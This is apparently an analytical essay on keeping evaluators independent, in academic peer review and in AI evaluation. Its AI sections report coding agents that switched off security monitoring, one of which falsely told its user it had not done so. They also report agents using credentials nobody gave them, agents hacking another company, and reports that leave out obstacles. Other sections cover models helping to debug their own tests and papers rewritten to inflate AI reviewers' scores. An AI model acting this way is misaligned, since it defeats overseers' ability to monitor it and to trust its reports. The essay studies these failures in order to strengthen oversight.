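When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so a flag was almost uninformative. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78% and 30%, which made a flag evidence of a flaw but still far from proof. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would be flawed.

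The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match, which may have made these flaws easier or harder to find than natural ones. The systems also used models that are now outdated, so the error rates may have changed. The benefit of logs is less likely to change, because a paper that reports one experiment looks the same whether the system ran one or five. A study plan filed before the first experiment, which some journals already accept, would give readers another way to detect the difference.

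### Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer

An author can also improve a verdict by presenting the same evidence differently. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had AI reviewers score them from 1 to 10. A model received each paper with its AI review and rewrote the text without running new experiments. The AI reviewers then scored the new version.

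The researchers tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across all 24 combinations. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25, and no person checked the result. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

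One objection is that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting aimed at the reviewer's preferences and left the science unchanged. This reply is persuasive where the rewriting added unsupported interpretations, but less so where it only made the text easier to follow. Asking human experts to score both versions blind would show how much of the increase came from better writing. Some of the increase may also come from self-preference, since both rewriting models were GPT models and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did.

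Authors can also exploit human reviewers' tastes, but those vary from one reviewer to the next. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores, so an author who finds a style that raises one AI reviewer's scores can expect it to raise others' too. This could already matter at ICLR, where detection software classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated.

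AI reviewers may also pass papers that are unsound, since language models have struggled to find errors in manuscripts reliably.

### Telling omission, error and deceit apart

Agents also write reports on their own tasks, and these can leave out what went wrong. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check ten files, one of which is missing. The agent checks nine and reports that it found no problems. The engineer can't tell from this report whether it reflects an omission, an error, or deceit. It is an omission if the agent noticed that the file was missing and simply didn't mention it, an error if the agent miscounted, and deceit if the agent left the file out because a misleading report was more likely to get the work accepted.

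Comparing the agent's report with a complete log shows that the report omits something, but not why. To test whether the omission was a mistake, researchers can copy the agent's conversation at the point where it wrote the report and ask the copy directly whether any files were missing. If the copy answers correctly, the agent had the information but left it out of the report.

Young made a similar comparison by searching for words related to the hint in the models' reasoning and final answers. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The models had therefore usually processed the hint, but a supervisor who read only the answers would usually not learn of it. Young describes this as suppression, but the instructions told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so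 the models may simply have answered a narrow question briefly.

Testing for deceit requires changing what the agent gains by leaving out an obstacle. Researchers could tell the agent in a random half of trials that the engineer will reject incomplete work, and in the other half that a clear account of any obstacle counts as success. If the agent leaves out obstacles only because it habitually writes short summaries, it should do so about equally often in both halves. If it leaves them out more often when told that incomplete work will be rejected, the incentive is causing some of the omissions.

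Simply telling the agent to report every obstacle would be a weaker test. If it then omitted fewer, many of the earlier omissions probably came from reporting habits, because an agent cannot report an obstacle it has not noticed. But the instruction might also make the agent check its work more carefully and so notice more obstacles. The result would not rule out deceit either, since an agent that left out obstacles to get its work accepted might still report them when told to. Consultancy experiments cannot settle this. They measure how well a judge resists a misleading argument, but because researchers assign the wrong answers, they do not measure how often a model would mislead a judge unprompted.

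Luo and colleagues came closer to testing whether the research systems choose measures that flatter their results. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and used wrong labels to lower the score on one or the other. A system choosing the more flattering measure would have reported whichever score was higher. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score.

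## Observations from AI companies that use models in their own evaluation

In most experiments on models as test writers, graders and advocates, researchers knew the right verdict or could compare several verdicts. A company evaluating a new model rarely knows the right verdict or has several to compare. Company reports show that models now help with many stages of their own evaluation, but it is much harder to tell how much this changes the results.

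### A model that debugged its own tests

The clearest disclosure is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Because of time pressure, the company used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems.

Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software used to measure it. The company also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because its current training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of this kind and it had found no evidence of them in the model. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing countermeasures.

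Critics called this reasoning circular, since the search for bad goals may have relied on software that the model had helped to repair. The objection is fair but doesn't apply to all the evidence. Anthropic's staff used the model in their own work before release, researchers examined its internal activity as well as its answers, and outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran tests. One of those groups, Apollo Research, learned little from its tests because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

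The argument about hidden goals also leaves out a more ordinary source of error, which is checking only the failures. Suppose a model truly succeeds at 700 of 1,000 tasks. Bugs in the test software mark 50 of its successes as failures and 50 of its failures as successes, so the errors cancel out and the score is still 70%. Someone then asks the model to investigate its failures. It finds and fixes the 50 successes wrongly marked as failures, but nobody examines the passes, so the score rises to 75% even though every fix was correct. A human engineer who looked only at failures would cause the same distortion, but a model debugging its own evaluation could also misread a task the same way it did when attempting it, and wrongly conclude that the test was at fault.

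Anthropic could measure the combined effect by keeping a copy of the test software from before the model repaired it. Engineers who had not seen the model's repairs would fix the copy, and the company would score the same responses with both versions. Without such a comparison, the disclosure shows that the practice occurred but not how much it distorted the results, if at all.

The admission also made Anthropic look worse than a company that says nothing about who debugs its tests. In Grossman's market, buyers would assume the worst about a silent seller, but only if they know the seller has something to disclose. Readers of a system card usually don't know whether a model helped repair the tests. Counting such admissions is therefore a better way to identify candid companies than compromised evaluations.

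### Models as scenario writers, graders and monitors

Claude models also did much of the testing of Opus 4.6. In an automated behavioural audit, one model generates a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation. Anthropic assessed thousands of transcripts this way, far more than its staff could have read closely. This volume makes rare behaviour easier to find, but the audits include only situations that a model generated and detect only faults that a model flagged.

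A model can also find things people miss. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff noticed a few cases in which the model had taken reckless steps to finish a task, such as using login credentials nobody had given it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, then searched the records of coding sessions and found more examples. Its findings are good evidence that the staff's reports were incomplete, but weaker evidence of how common the behaviour was, because the older model may have overlooked conduct that it would also have judged acceptable.

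Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy then made the final decision about which level of safeguards the model needed.

Human judgment mattered most where the automated tests had stopped being informative. To assess whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, because the model had exceeded most of the thresholds on the short tasks meant to rule this out. None of those surveyed thought the model could do it with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Although these employees were independent of the model, they were judging their own employer's product.

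According to the news site AiNews, OpenAI built a system to monitor the coding agents that its own employees use every day. GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, grades records of what the agents did, and human teams receive the alerts. This evidence comes from real work, so it is less artificial than a test, but people mostly see what the monitor selects.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which its new model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it, so the drop does not by itself show that Astra behaved better. If the monitor detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many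 flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

People could test this by reading a random sample of the records that the monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged records contains a case the monitor missed. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 records, more than half of the simulation. Having people review just the flagged cases takes much less work, but it can only correct false alarms.

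Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its results. Real tasks from inside the company should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, although a simulation can still contain clues.

The AI news site Transformer highlighted another result, which OpenAI chose to show in a graph before Astra's release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. A later test created similar conditions by tempting Astra to cheat on hard problems, and its cheating rate was 0.0%. Transformer is suspicious of the graph but acknowledges that the full system card contains extensive results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

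The strength of a zero result also depends on the number of attempts. Finding no cheating in 300 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which could mean many incidents across millions of tasks. And a developer that already knows which failure a test will look for can train against it. A zero is then decent evidence that the company has dealt with that failure, but not that the model wouldn't cheat when given a different opportunity.

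### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents interfered with monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Both happened during internal coding work, and the company did not place them in its most severe category, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

In the first case, on October 3, an agent using the model GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's workplace chat, and it treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.

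OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. An agent using GPT-6 Astra was assigned to move a program, and it removed the program's monitoring to match another version used as a reference. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This rules out the possibility that they weakened the monitoring without noticing it, but it does not establish that they wanted to escape scrutiny. An agent that gives too much weight to finishing the task, or to following an instruction literally, could do the same to any feature that seemed to be in the way.

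OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is making monitoring harder for agents to disable and developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. One such test could give agents the same coding job with two features that conflict with the instructions, a safety monitor and something harmless, such as a usage counter. If agents removed both equally often, over-persistence would be the better explanation. If they removed the monitor more often, OpenAI would have reason to suspect that they tend to evade monitoring.

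Over-persistence would explain why the agent removed the monitor, but not so easily why it falsely denied doing so. The agent may have lost track of what it had done, or written a reassuring summary without checking. An innocent mistake is possible but less likely, because the agent had considered the monitor earlier. Whether the denial was a mistake or a lie, the user received a false record, and comparing the two versions of the program would have exposed it.

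Two cases don't show how often this happens. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Estimating a rate would also require the number of jobs in which an agent could have weakened its monitoring, and even a full count of known cases would leave out successful concealment. Retraction counts at journals have the same gap, but a paper approved by a fake reviewer stays in print for others to examine, whereas an agent that disables its monitor may remove the evidence that would prompt an investigation.

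### Which model and which score to publish

Developers also select evidence without a model's help when they decide which version to test and which score to publish. Their choices are sometimes cautious rather than self-serving. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, it tried several versions from different stages of training and took the highest score, which on such a test is the most concerning result.

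On tests that customers use to compare products, the same choice would make the developer's model look better. The Opus 4.6 card shows how much such a choice can change a comparison. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, Opus scored 65.4%. OpenAI's competing model scored 57.5% with one set of supporting software and 64.7% with another, so Opus led by either about 8 points or less than 1. Anthropic used OpenAI's higher score in its main comparison and gave both scores in the notes, so readers can correct for the choice.

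They could not see the choices behind Chatbot Arena, for several years the best-known ranking of language models. Visitors to its website ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from the results of paired contests. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the expected share of votes for the first is

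1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Companies could test unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the scores and publish only the version they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified ten such versions from Google and 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 from Meta including those on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts come from a sample of the site's contests, so the true numbers could be higher. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

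To see how much a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the normal margin of error. This is correct. With a margin of about 21 points on each score, chance would produce a gap of 17 or more about one time in four. But a company that publishes its best result benefits from such chance differences, so the reply does not answer the objection.

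The larger dispute is about how much scores are inflated. The table converts each estimate into the share of votes that a model with an inflated score would win against an equally good one.

| Estimate | Extra points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | 11 | 51.6% |
| Singh and colleagues, gap between identical copies | 17 | 52.4% |
| Singh and colleagues, gap between two versions | 38 | 55.4% |
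| Singh and colleagues, simulation of 20 versions | 50 | 57.1% |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation of 10 versions | 100 | 64.0% |

The last two rows come from different parts of the same paper and must describe different simulations, because trying more versions never lowers the expected best score. Arena also points out that the researchers chose how much the simulated versions varied, and that this choice determines the result. The simulations are therefore good evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

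Arena's 11 points cover only luck, but a company that tests 27 versions is also looking for real differences among them. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation, the best of the 27 results will be about 28 points above the average version. On average, half of that is luck, which disappears as new votes come in, and half is a real advantage with Arena's voters. Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit of testing. That is reasonable if the voters' preferences match what users elsewhere need, but a version can also win votes because people enjoy its manner in a short conversation.

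In April 2025 the operators of the voting site said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version scored significantly worse when the site tested it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders could measure the distortion, because the same voters judged both the model Meta had promoted and the one people could download.

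Private testing also gives companies data they can train on. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such data by training a model on different mixtures of examples. With no examples from Chatbot Arena, the model won 23.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. When 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. Still, the experiment shows that training on an evaluator's questions can raise a score much more than it raises general ability, as the theory of fixed task lists predicts.

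Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many private versions a company may test at once, for example to three. The site, then called LMArena, adopted neither recommendation in the revised policy it published in May 2025. Under that policy, all developers may test several private versions if there is capacity, and LMArena reports the results to them privately. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

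This helps, but the threshold is generous. The best of ten equally good versions would still gain about two-thirds as much from luck as the best of 50. And if the votes from private testing still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point inflation to about 7 points. Publishing the number of versions tested would let readers correct for this themselves. The policy did promise to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that others could reproduce the ranking.

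Later rules address what happened with Llama 4 more directly. The April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model Arena tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This rule prevents a developer from substituting a different model after testing, but a developer that tries 27 versions and picks the one that scores best can still truthfully give the confirmation.

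Arena now also records changes to its scoring in a public *Leaderboard Changelog*. In autumn 2026 it changed how it measures agents' reliability at running computer commands, which moved many models in the ranking, and it promised to publish recalculated scores. Arena addressed its explanation of the change to "the community and our customers". If those customers include the developers it ranks, Arena has some of the same reasons to please them that pollution auditors in Gujarat had to please the factories that paid them.

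## Before-and-after evidence from journal reforms

Arena is still adjusting its rules, but journals have been reforming theirs for more than a decade. Publishers usually changed the rules in a hurry after a scandal and did not compare manipulation before and after, so their record is less informative than it could be. The best evidence comes from two reforms that researchers have studied closely: deciding whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and assigning reviewers partly at random.

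### Ending author suggestions

In November 2014 an editor at BioMed Central noticed misspelled reviewer names and odd email addresses, many of which changed after the reviews were in. The publisher told its journals that it would "temporarily switch off" the form on which authors suggested reviewers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher discovers 50 manuscripts involving fake peer reviewers*. Four months later the form was still off and other publishers had switched theirs off too, according to BioMed Central's *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015). *PLOS ONE* also stopped letting authors suggest reviewers.

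After BioMed Central's change, the names of suggested reviewers no longer went straight into the reviewing system. Editors could still invite authors to name reviewers in a cover letter, with an institutional email address or other details to help verify their identities. This probably made invented reviewers harder to use, but the publisher released no count of fake reviewers from before and after the change. A count of attempts would also have overstated the harm, since editors had not used the suggested reviewers in many of the 50 or so suspect manuscripts.

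The *Journal of Neurochemistry* stopped letting authors suggest reviewers because of bias, not fraud. Its publisher, Wiley, had searched for signs of fake reviews, such as a few lines of praise from a personal email address, and found little cause for concern. But the journal accepted 52% of papers with at least one author-suggested reviewer and 32% of the rest, although its editors rated reviews from suggested reviewers and other reviewers equally good. In Retraction Watch's *Why one journal will no longer accept author-suggested reviewers* (2018), the journal's editor, Jörg Schulz, explains that the size of this gap was the deciding factor.

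Dropping author suggestions seems to add little delay. Schulz's editors took two to three days to choose and invite reviewers, whether or not they used reviewers the author had suggested. The publisher F1000 required authors to suggest five reviewers, then gave the search to its own staff and made suggestions optional. It found that publication and review became significantly faster, but it gives no figures. A journal that relies on unpaid editors might not see the same benefit.

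A journal would need thousands of papers to measure how ending author-suggested reviewers affects its decisions. Suppose 40% of its papers had a suggested reviewer, their acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of other papers, and half of that gap came from the suggested reviewers' leniency. Ending suggestions would then lower the overall acceptance rate by 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 36%, the journal would need about 2,300 papers from before the change and as many from after it, and nothing else that affects acceptance could change in the meantime.

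### Checking who reviewers are

Many of the early fake reviewers used free email accounts, so publishers came to rely on institutional addresses, which universities issue to their members. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how impostors got around this. Staff at OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that most leading AI conferences use to manage reviewing, found 94 fake reviewer profiles during investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. Someone had confirmed each profile's email address by clicking a link. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and two used the domains of defunct institutions.

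Many universities let members and visitors create an email alias, an extra address for the same inbox. An impostor with a university account could create an alias resembling the name of a real researcher there, then sign up to review under that researcher's name and publication record. The impostor would ask to review their own paper, or adjust the profile so that the conference's software rated them a good match for it. Clicking the link sent to the alias proved that someone controlled the inbox, but not that they were the researcher named.

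Institutional addresses may still deter fraud. If a conference checks personal addresses more closely, most impostors who get through will have institutional ones, and the 94 profiles cannot show how many easier attempts failed. STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, asked 12 publishers how fraudsters had identified themselves in past cases. In STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), invented non-institutional addresses ranked first of ten methods and stolen institutional addresses ranked eighth. The publishers were making educated guesses about cases they had caught, so they may have underestimated the methods hardest to catch.

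Shah told Retraction Watch that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake, but that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they did any real damage.

In March 2025 STM proposed a framework of layered identity checks, which its *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* presents as a draft for consultation. A journal would first assess how much harm someone could do in a given role, so a guest editor might need stronger proof of identity than a co-author. People could then, for example, sign in through their university or use a profile on ORCID, a registry of researchers, with entries that an employer or publisher has confirmed. Checking a passport would be a last resort.

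A year later there was little sign of adoption. Tim Lloyd, a member of STM's working group, wrote in April 2026 that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. Lloyd runs a company that sells identity services, so he has an interest in wider adoption. ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025), a presentation on putting the framework into practice, recommends starting with optional checks and describes their effect on research integrity as "still a hypothesis".

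An optional check reveals little about the people who skip it. A reviewer without a verified identity may be an impostor or a retired professor who no longer has a university email address.

Mandatory identity checks could exclude many genuine researchers. If one in 200 profiles is fake, a conference with 10,000 reviewer profiles has 50 impostors. A check that stops 90% of impostors and wrongly stops 2% of everyone else would block 45 impostors and 199 genuine reviewers. Early-career researchers, independent scholars and people at institutions outside the existing sign-in networks would probably be overrepresented among those 199 reviewers. STM and Lloyd therefore want several alternative ways to prove identity, though each one gives impostors another system to attack.

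Shah and colleagues suggest checking that a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same account and having established researchers vouch for newcomers, with consequences if the newcomer turns out to be a fraud. OpenReview has adopted several of the study's recommendations, but too recently for the study to measure their effect.

### Vetting guest editors

Some publishers tightened their control of guest editors after mass retractions. The standards organisation ASTM International began investigating its *Journal of Testing and Evaluation* when a supplier noticed irregular patterns in the reviews for a special issue. The journal retracted more than 160 articles and introduced stricter controls on guest editors and reviewers, according to Retraction Watch.

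It will be years before retraction counts can show whether such vetting works, because retractions often come long after publication. *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, retracted 165 papers in 2026 that it had published between 2018 and 2025. A journal that tightened its vetting in 2025 would have few retractions among its newest papers in 2026 even if the vetting achieved nothing. A fairer comparison would count only retractions within, say, two years of publication, for papers from before and after the change. The journal would also have to check both groups equally thoroughly.

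Like guest editors, the journal's own associate editors are a weak point. They handled at least 50 of the 165 papers, and they were working with the authors on another publication or had often done so before.

Publishers often have rules against this, but authors and editors can break them if nobody checks. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes an analysis, presented in October 2026, which found that more than 10,000 papers from PLOS and MDPI breached the publishers' own policies on past collaboration between editors and authors. A breach doesn't mean the editor's decision was wrong, and the count doesn't show what share of papers is affected. The researchers found the breaches with a tool that searches publication data for past collaborations, so a publisher could presumably run a similar check before assigning a paper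 to an editor.

### Accepting studies before the results exist

Registered Reports address a different weakness, which is that authors can choose which results to report. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data, and reviewers assess the plan. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

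Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers published in the same journals around the same time, as *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes. *Registered reports* compared early versions of the format with ordinary papers in parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy.

| Measure | Registered studies | Ordinary papers |
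|---|---|---|
| Positive main results, Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Statistically significant tests, parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |

Part of the gap could exist because the two groups test different hypotheses. Studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they are unsure of the answer or want to repeat a study they doubt, and use ordinary papers for safer predictions.

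True hypotheses alone are unlikely to explain why 96% of the results in the ordinary papers were positive. Even when a hypothesis is true, a study can fail to support it by chance. If every hypothesis in those papers were true, and each study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, about 90% of the results would be positive. Many real studies have a lower chance than that. The 96% rate therefore suggests that some negative results went unpublished, or that researchers adjusted their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the data.

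Leaving negative studies unpublished may not fully explain such a high rate of positive results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. The same selection would raise a positive rate of 44% to only about 62%. The rest of the gap would have to come from stronger selection, flexible analysis or easier hypotheses, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

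The parapsychology results are useful because most scientists think the effects do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The registered studies' rate of 8.4% (margin of error 4.0% to 16.8%) is compatible with that, but the ordinary papers' 28.4% is not. Differences in topic did not explain the gap. The comparison covers only 60 papers, but it is a rare case where there is good reason to think the lower rate is more accurate.

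Registered Reports seem to be at least as good and as interesting as ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the Registered Reports as much more rigorous and equally novel.

The format offers less protection against fabrication, because reviewers approve a plan but do not watch the experiment. Researchers could also run the study before submitting the plan.

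### Assigning reviewers partly at random

Large computer science conferences must find reviewers for thousands of papers within days, so they mostly use software. The software scores how well each reviewer fits each paper, based partly on the reviewer's publications and partly on their bids, which are requests to review particular papers. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who understands this can bid for a friend's paper and have a very good chance of getting it.

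Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the chance that a dishonest reviewer gets a particular paper. The organisers cap the probability of any reviewer being paired with any paper, for example at 50%. The software finds the probabilities that give the best expected fit within the cap, then uses them to draw a random assignment that gives every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. With a 50% cap, a dishonest reviewer has at most a 50% chance of getting a particular paper, whatever they bid.

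The cap means some papers get a less suitable reviewer. On data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible fit score. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) puts the usual loss at 5% to 15%. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, found losses of 0.1% to 0.8% on four datasets with a much looser cap of 90%.

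Fit scores are only the software's estimate of who would write a good review. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, therefore used reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, including ratings from a round of AAAI 2022 in which the organisers assigned 8,450 papers with a 52% cap on the probability of any pairing. Because the software had drawn the assignment at random with known probabilities, the researchers could estimate the ratings under the usual method by giving more weight to pairings that would have been more likely without the cap. The cap reduced self-rated expertise only slightly. This measure is also indirect, because a reviewer who feels less expert may not miss more errors.

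Researchers have measured the drawbacks of randomisation better than its benefits, because organisers don't know which reviewers are colluding. The cap mathematically guarantees a limit on each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper, but that limit doesn't apply to a group's combined chance. With a 50% cap and independent draws, three colluding reviewers have up to an 87.5% chance that at least one of them is assigned the paper. One person with three fake profiles has the same chance, and Shah and colleagues found people who had created several.

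Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how this depends on the size of the conference. If each paper has *R* reviewers drawn purely at random from a pool of *A*, and the author has *m* allies in it, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at most

*Rm* / (*A* − 1)

An author with 19 allies among 10,000 reviewers and four reviewers per paper therefore has a chance of less than 0.8%, and it shrinks as the conference grows. But if the conference grants each ally's bid with probability *π*, the chance is at least

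1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*

no matter how large the pool is. Granting just 10% of bids gives the same author a chance of at least 86%. To keep it below 10%, the conference would have to grant no more than about 0.55% of such bids, far below a cap of 50% or 90%.

Conferences can also target suspicious patterns directly. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, Cui and colleagues counted 86 cases in which two reviewers bid for each other's papers and both got them. Randomisation with a 90% cap left the number at 86. Adding a penalty for such exchanges, along with other safeguards, reduced it to one and lowered the fit score by 2.6%.

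### Where manipulation moved

Displacement occurs when closing one route for manipulation moves it to another. For example, a ban on two-way exchanges still allows a ring of three, in which each member reviews the next one's paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* points out that a ban on rings up to any given size fails against a ring with one more member.

Other reforms seem to have had a similar result. *PLOS ONE* stopped asking authors to suggest reviewers, and its largest known case of manipulation later involved editors whom authors had requested. Publishers came to trust university addresses, and impostors created aliases. Manipulation can also move between publishers. Frontiers investigated a network of authors and editors behind 122 of its articles and linked it to more than 4,000 articles in journals owned by seven other companies, so a network excluded by one publisher would still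 have many other journals to use.

These cases are weaker evidence of displacement than they look, because none follows the same people from the old route to the new one. Some of the later routes were in use before the reforms. For example, an intruder took over an editor's account at Elsevier in 2012, two years before BioMed Central switched off its form. The clearest case of displacement is the Indian company that sold guaranteed publication and changed its list of journals after an index dropped some of them.

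A reform that shifts manipulation to a different route can still be worthwhile if the new route is harder. Anyone can create a free email account, but an alias requires access to a university account or an accomplice who has one. Lloyd argues that paper mills depend on cheap, automated methods, so even small extra costs could make many of them unprofitable. This is plausible but untested. However, the new route can do more damage than the old one, since a compromised editor can accept dozens of papers.

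### What can be concluded without control groups

Few reforms had a control group because publishers usually introduced them for every paper at once. Publishers also tended to act just after a scandal, when manipulation may have been unusually high and likely to fall anyway. They searched harder for fraud at the same time, which raises the number of cases found. A simple count of cases could therefore go up or down whether or not the reform worked.

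Comparing reformed journals with others does not fully solve the problem, because authors can send manipulated papers to unreformed journals instead. Suppose two journals each receive 100 manipulated papers a year, and a reform at one drives 40 of them to the other. The first will then receive 60 and the second 140. Comparing the two would suggest that the reform cut manipulation by 57%, although the total is unchanged. A large publisher could reduce this bias by randomly choosing whole fields in which to introduce a reform, so that authors would have fewer unreformed journals to turn to.

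Some conclusions do not depend on a before-and-after comparison. A single counterexample shows that a confirmed university address does not prove identity, and OpenReview found 92 counterexamples. The limit on a reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper follows from how the software draws assignments. The choice of hypotheses does not easily explain a success rate as high as the 96% in ordinary papers. But there is no good evidence yet that ending authors' reviewer suggestions, vetting guest editors or checking identities has reduced total manipulation. The main reason to end suggestions is that the reviewers authors choose are lenient, which would justify ending them even if every reviewer were real.

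## Rules for evaluator independence and how AI oversight measures up

Publishers mostly adopted their reforms one at a time, so there is little evidence on how the reforms work together. Still, the fraud cases, the comparisons of reviewers and the experiments on models point towards six rules that would make it harder for an evaluated party to distort a verdict.

### Six rules and the objections to them

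| Rule | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated party may propose evidence, but someone else selects it | Author-suggested reviewers were more favourable than other reviewers of the same papers | Time, and some loss of inside knowledge |
| Proof of who the evaluators are comes through a channel that the evaluated party does not supply | Authors gave journals reviewer addresses that led back to themselves | Some genuine evaluators fail the check |
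| The evaluator fixes tests and pass marks before seeing results | Main results were positive in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of ordinary papers | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| The answer key or grader comes from outside the model's family | Wrong answers in their own keys caused most of the gain when models wrote their own tests | Human experts are scarce, and outside models may be weaker |
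| The evaluated party reports everything it ran, including discarded runs | An AI auditor was right about 74% of research projects with logs and code, and 51% with only the paper | Far more to read, and a risk to confidential information |
| Someone other than the evaluated party appoints, pays and spot-checks the evaluator | A reform of this kind cut false reports of compliance in Gujarat by about 80% | A central fund and repeated measurements |

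The evaluated party should be free to propose evidence because it often knows most about its own weak points. But an evaluator who only chooses from its list will miss whatever the list leaves out. If the online shop's coding agent proposes forty tests and none involves a return near the deadline, ten drawn at random will miss the deadline too, so the engineer has to be able to add tests. A theoretical result also counts against this rule. Di Tillio and colleagues showed that evidence picked by the evaluated party can be worth more than a random sample. But this requires the evaluator to know, or be able to work out, how many results the party chose from, and readers of AI companies' reports rarely can.

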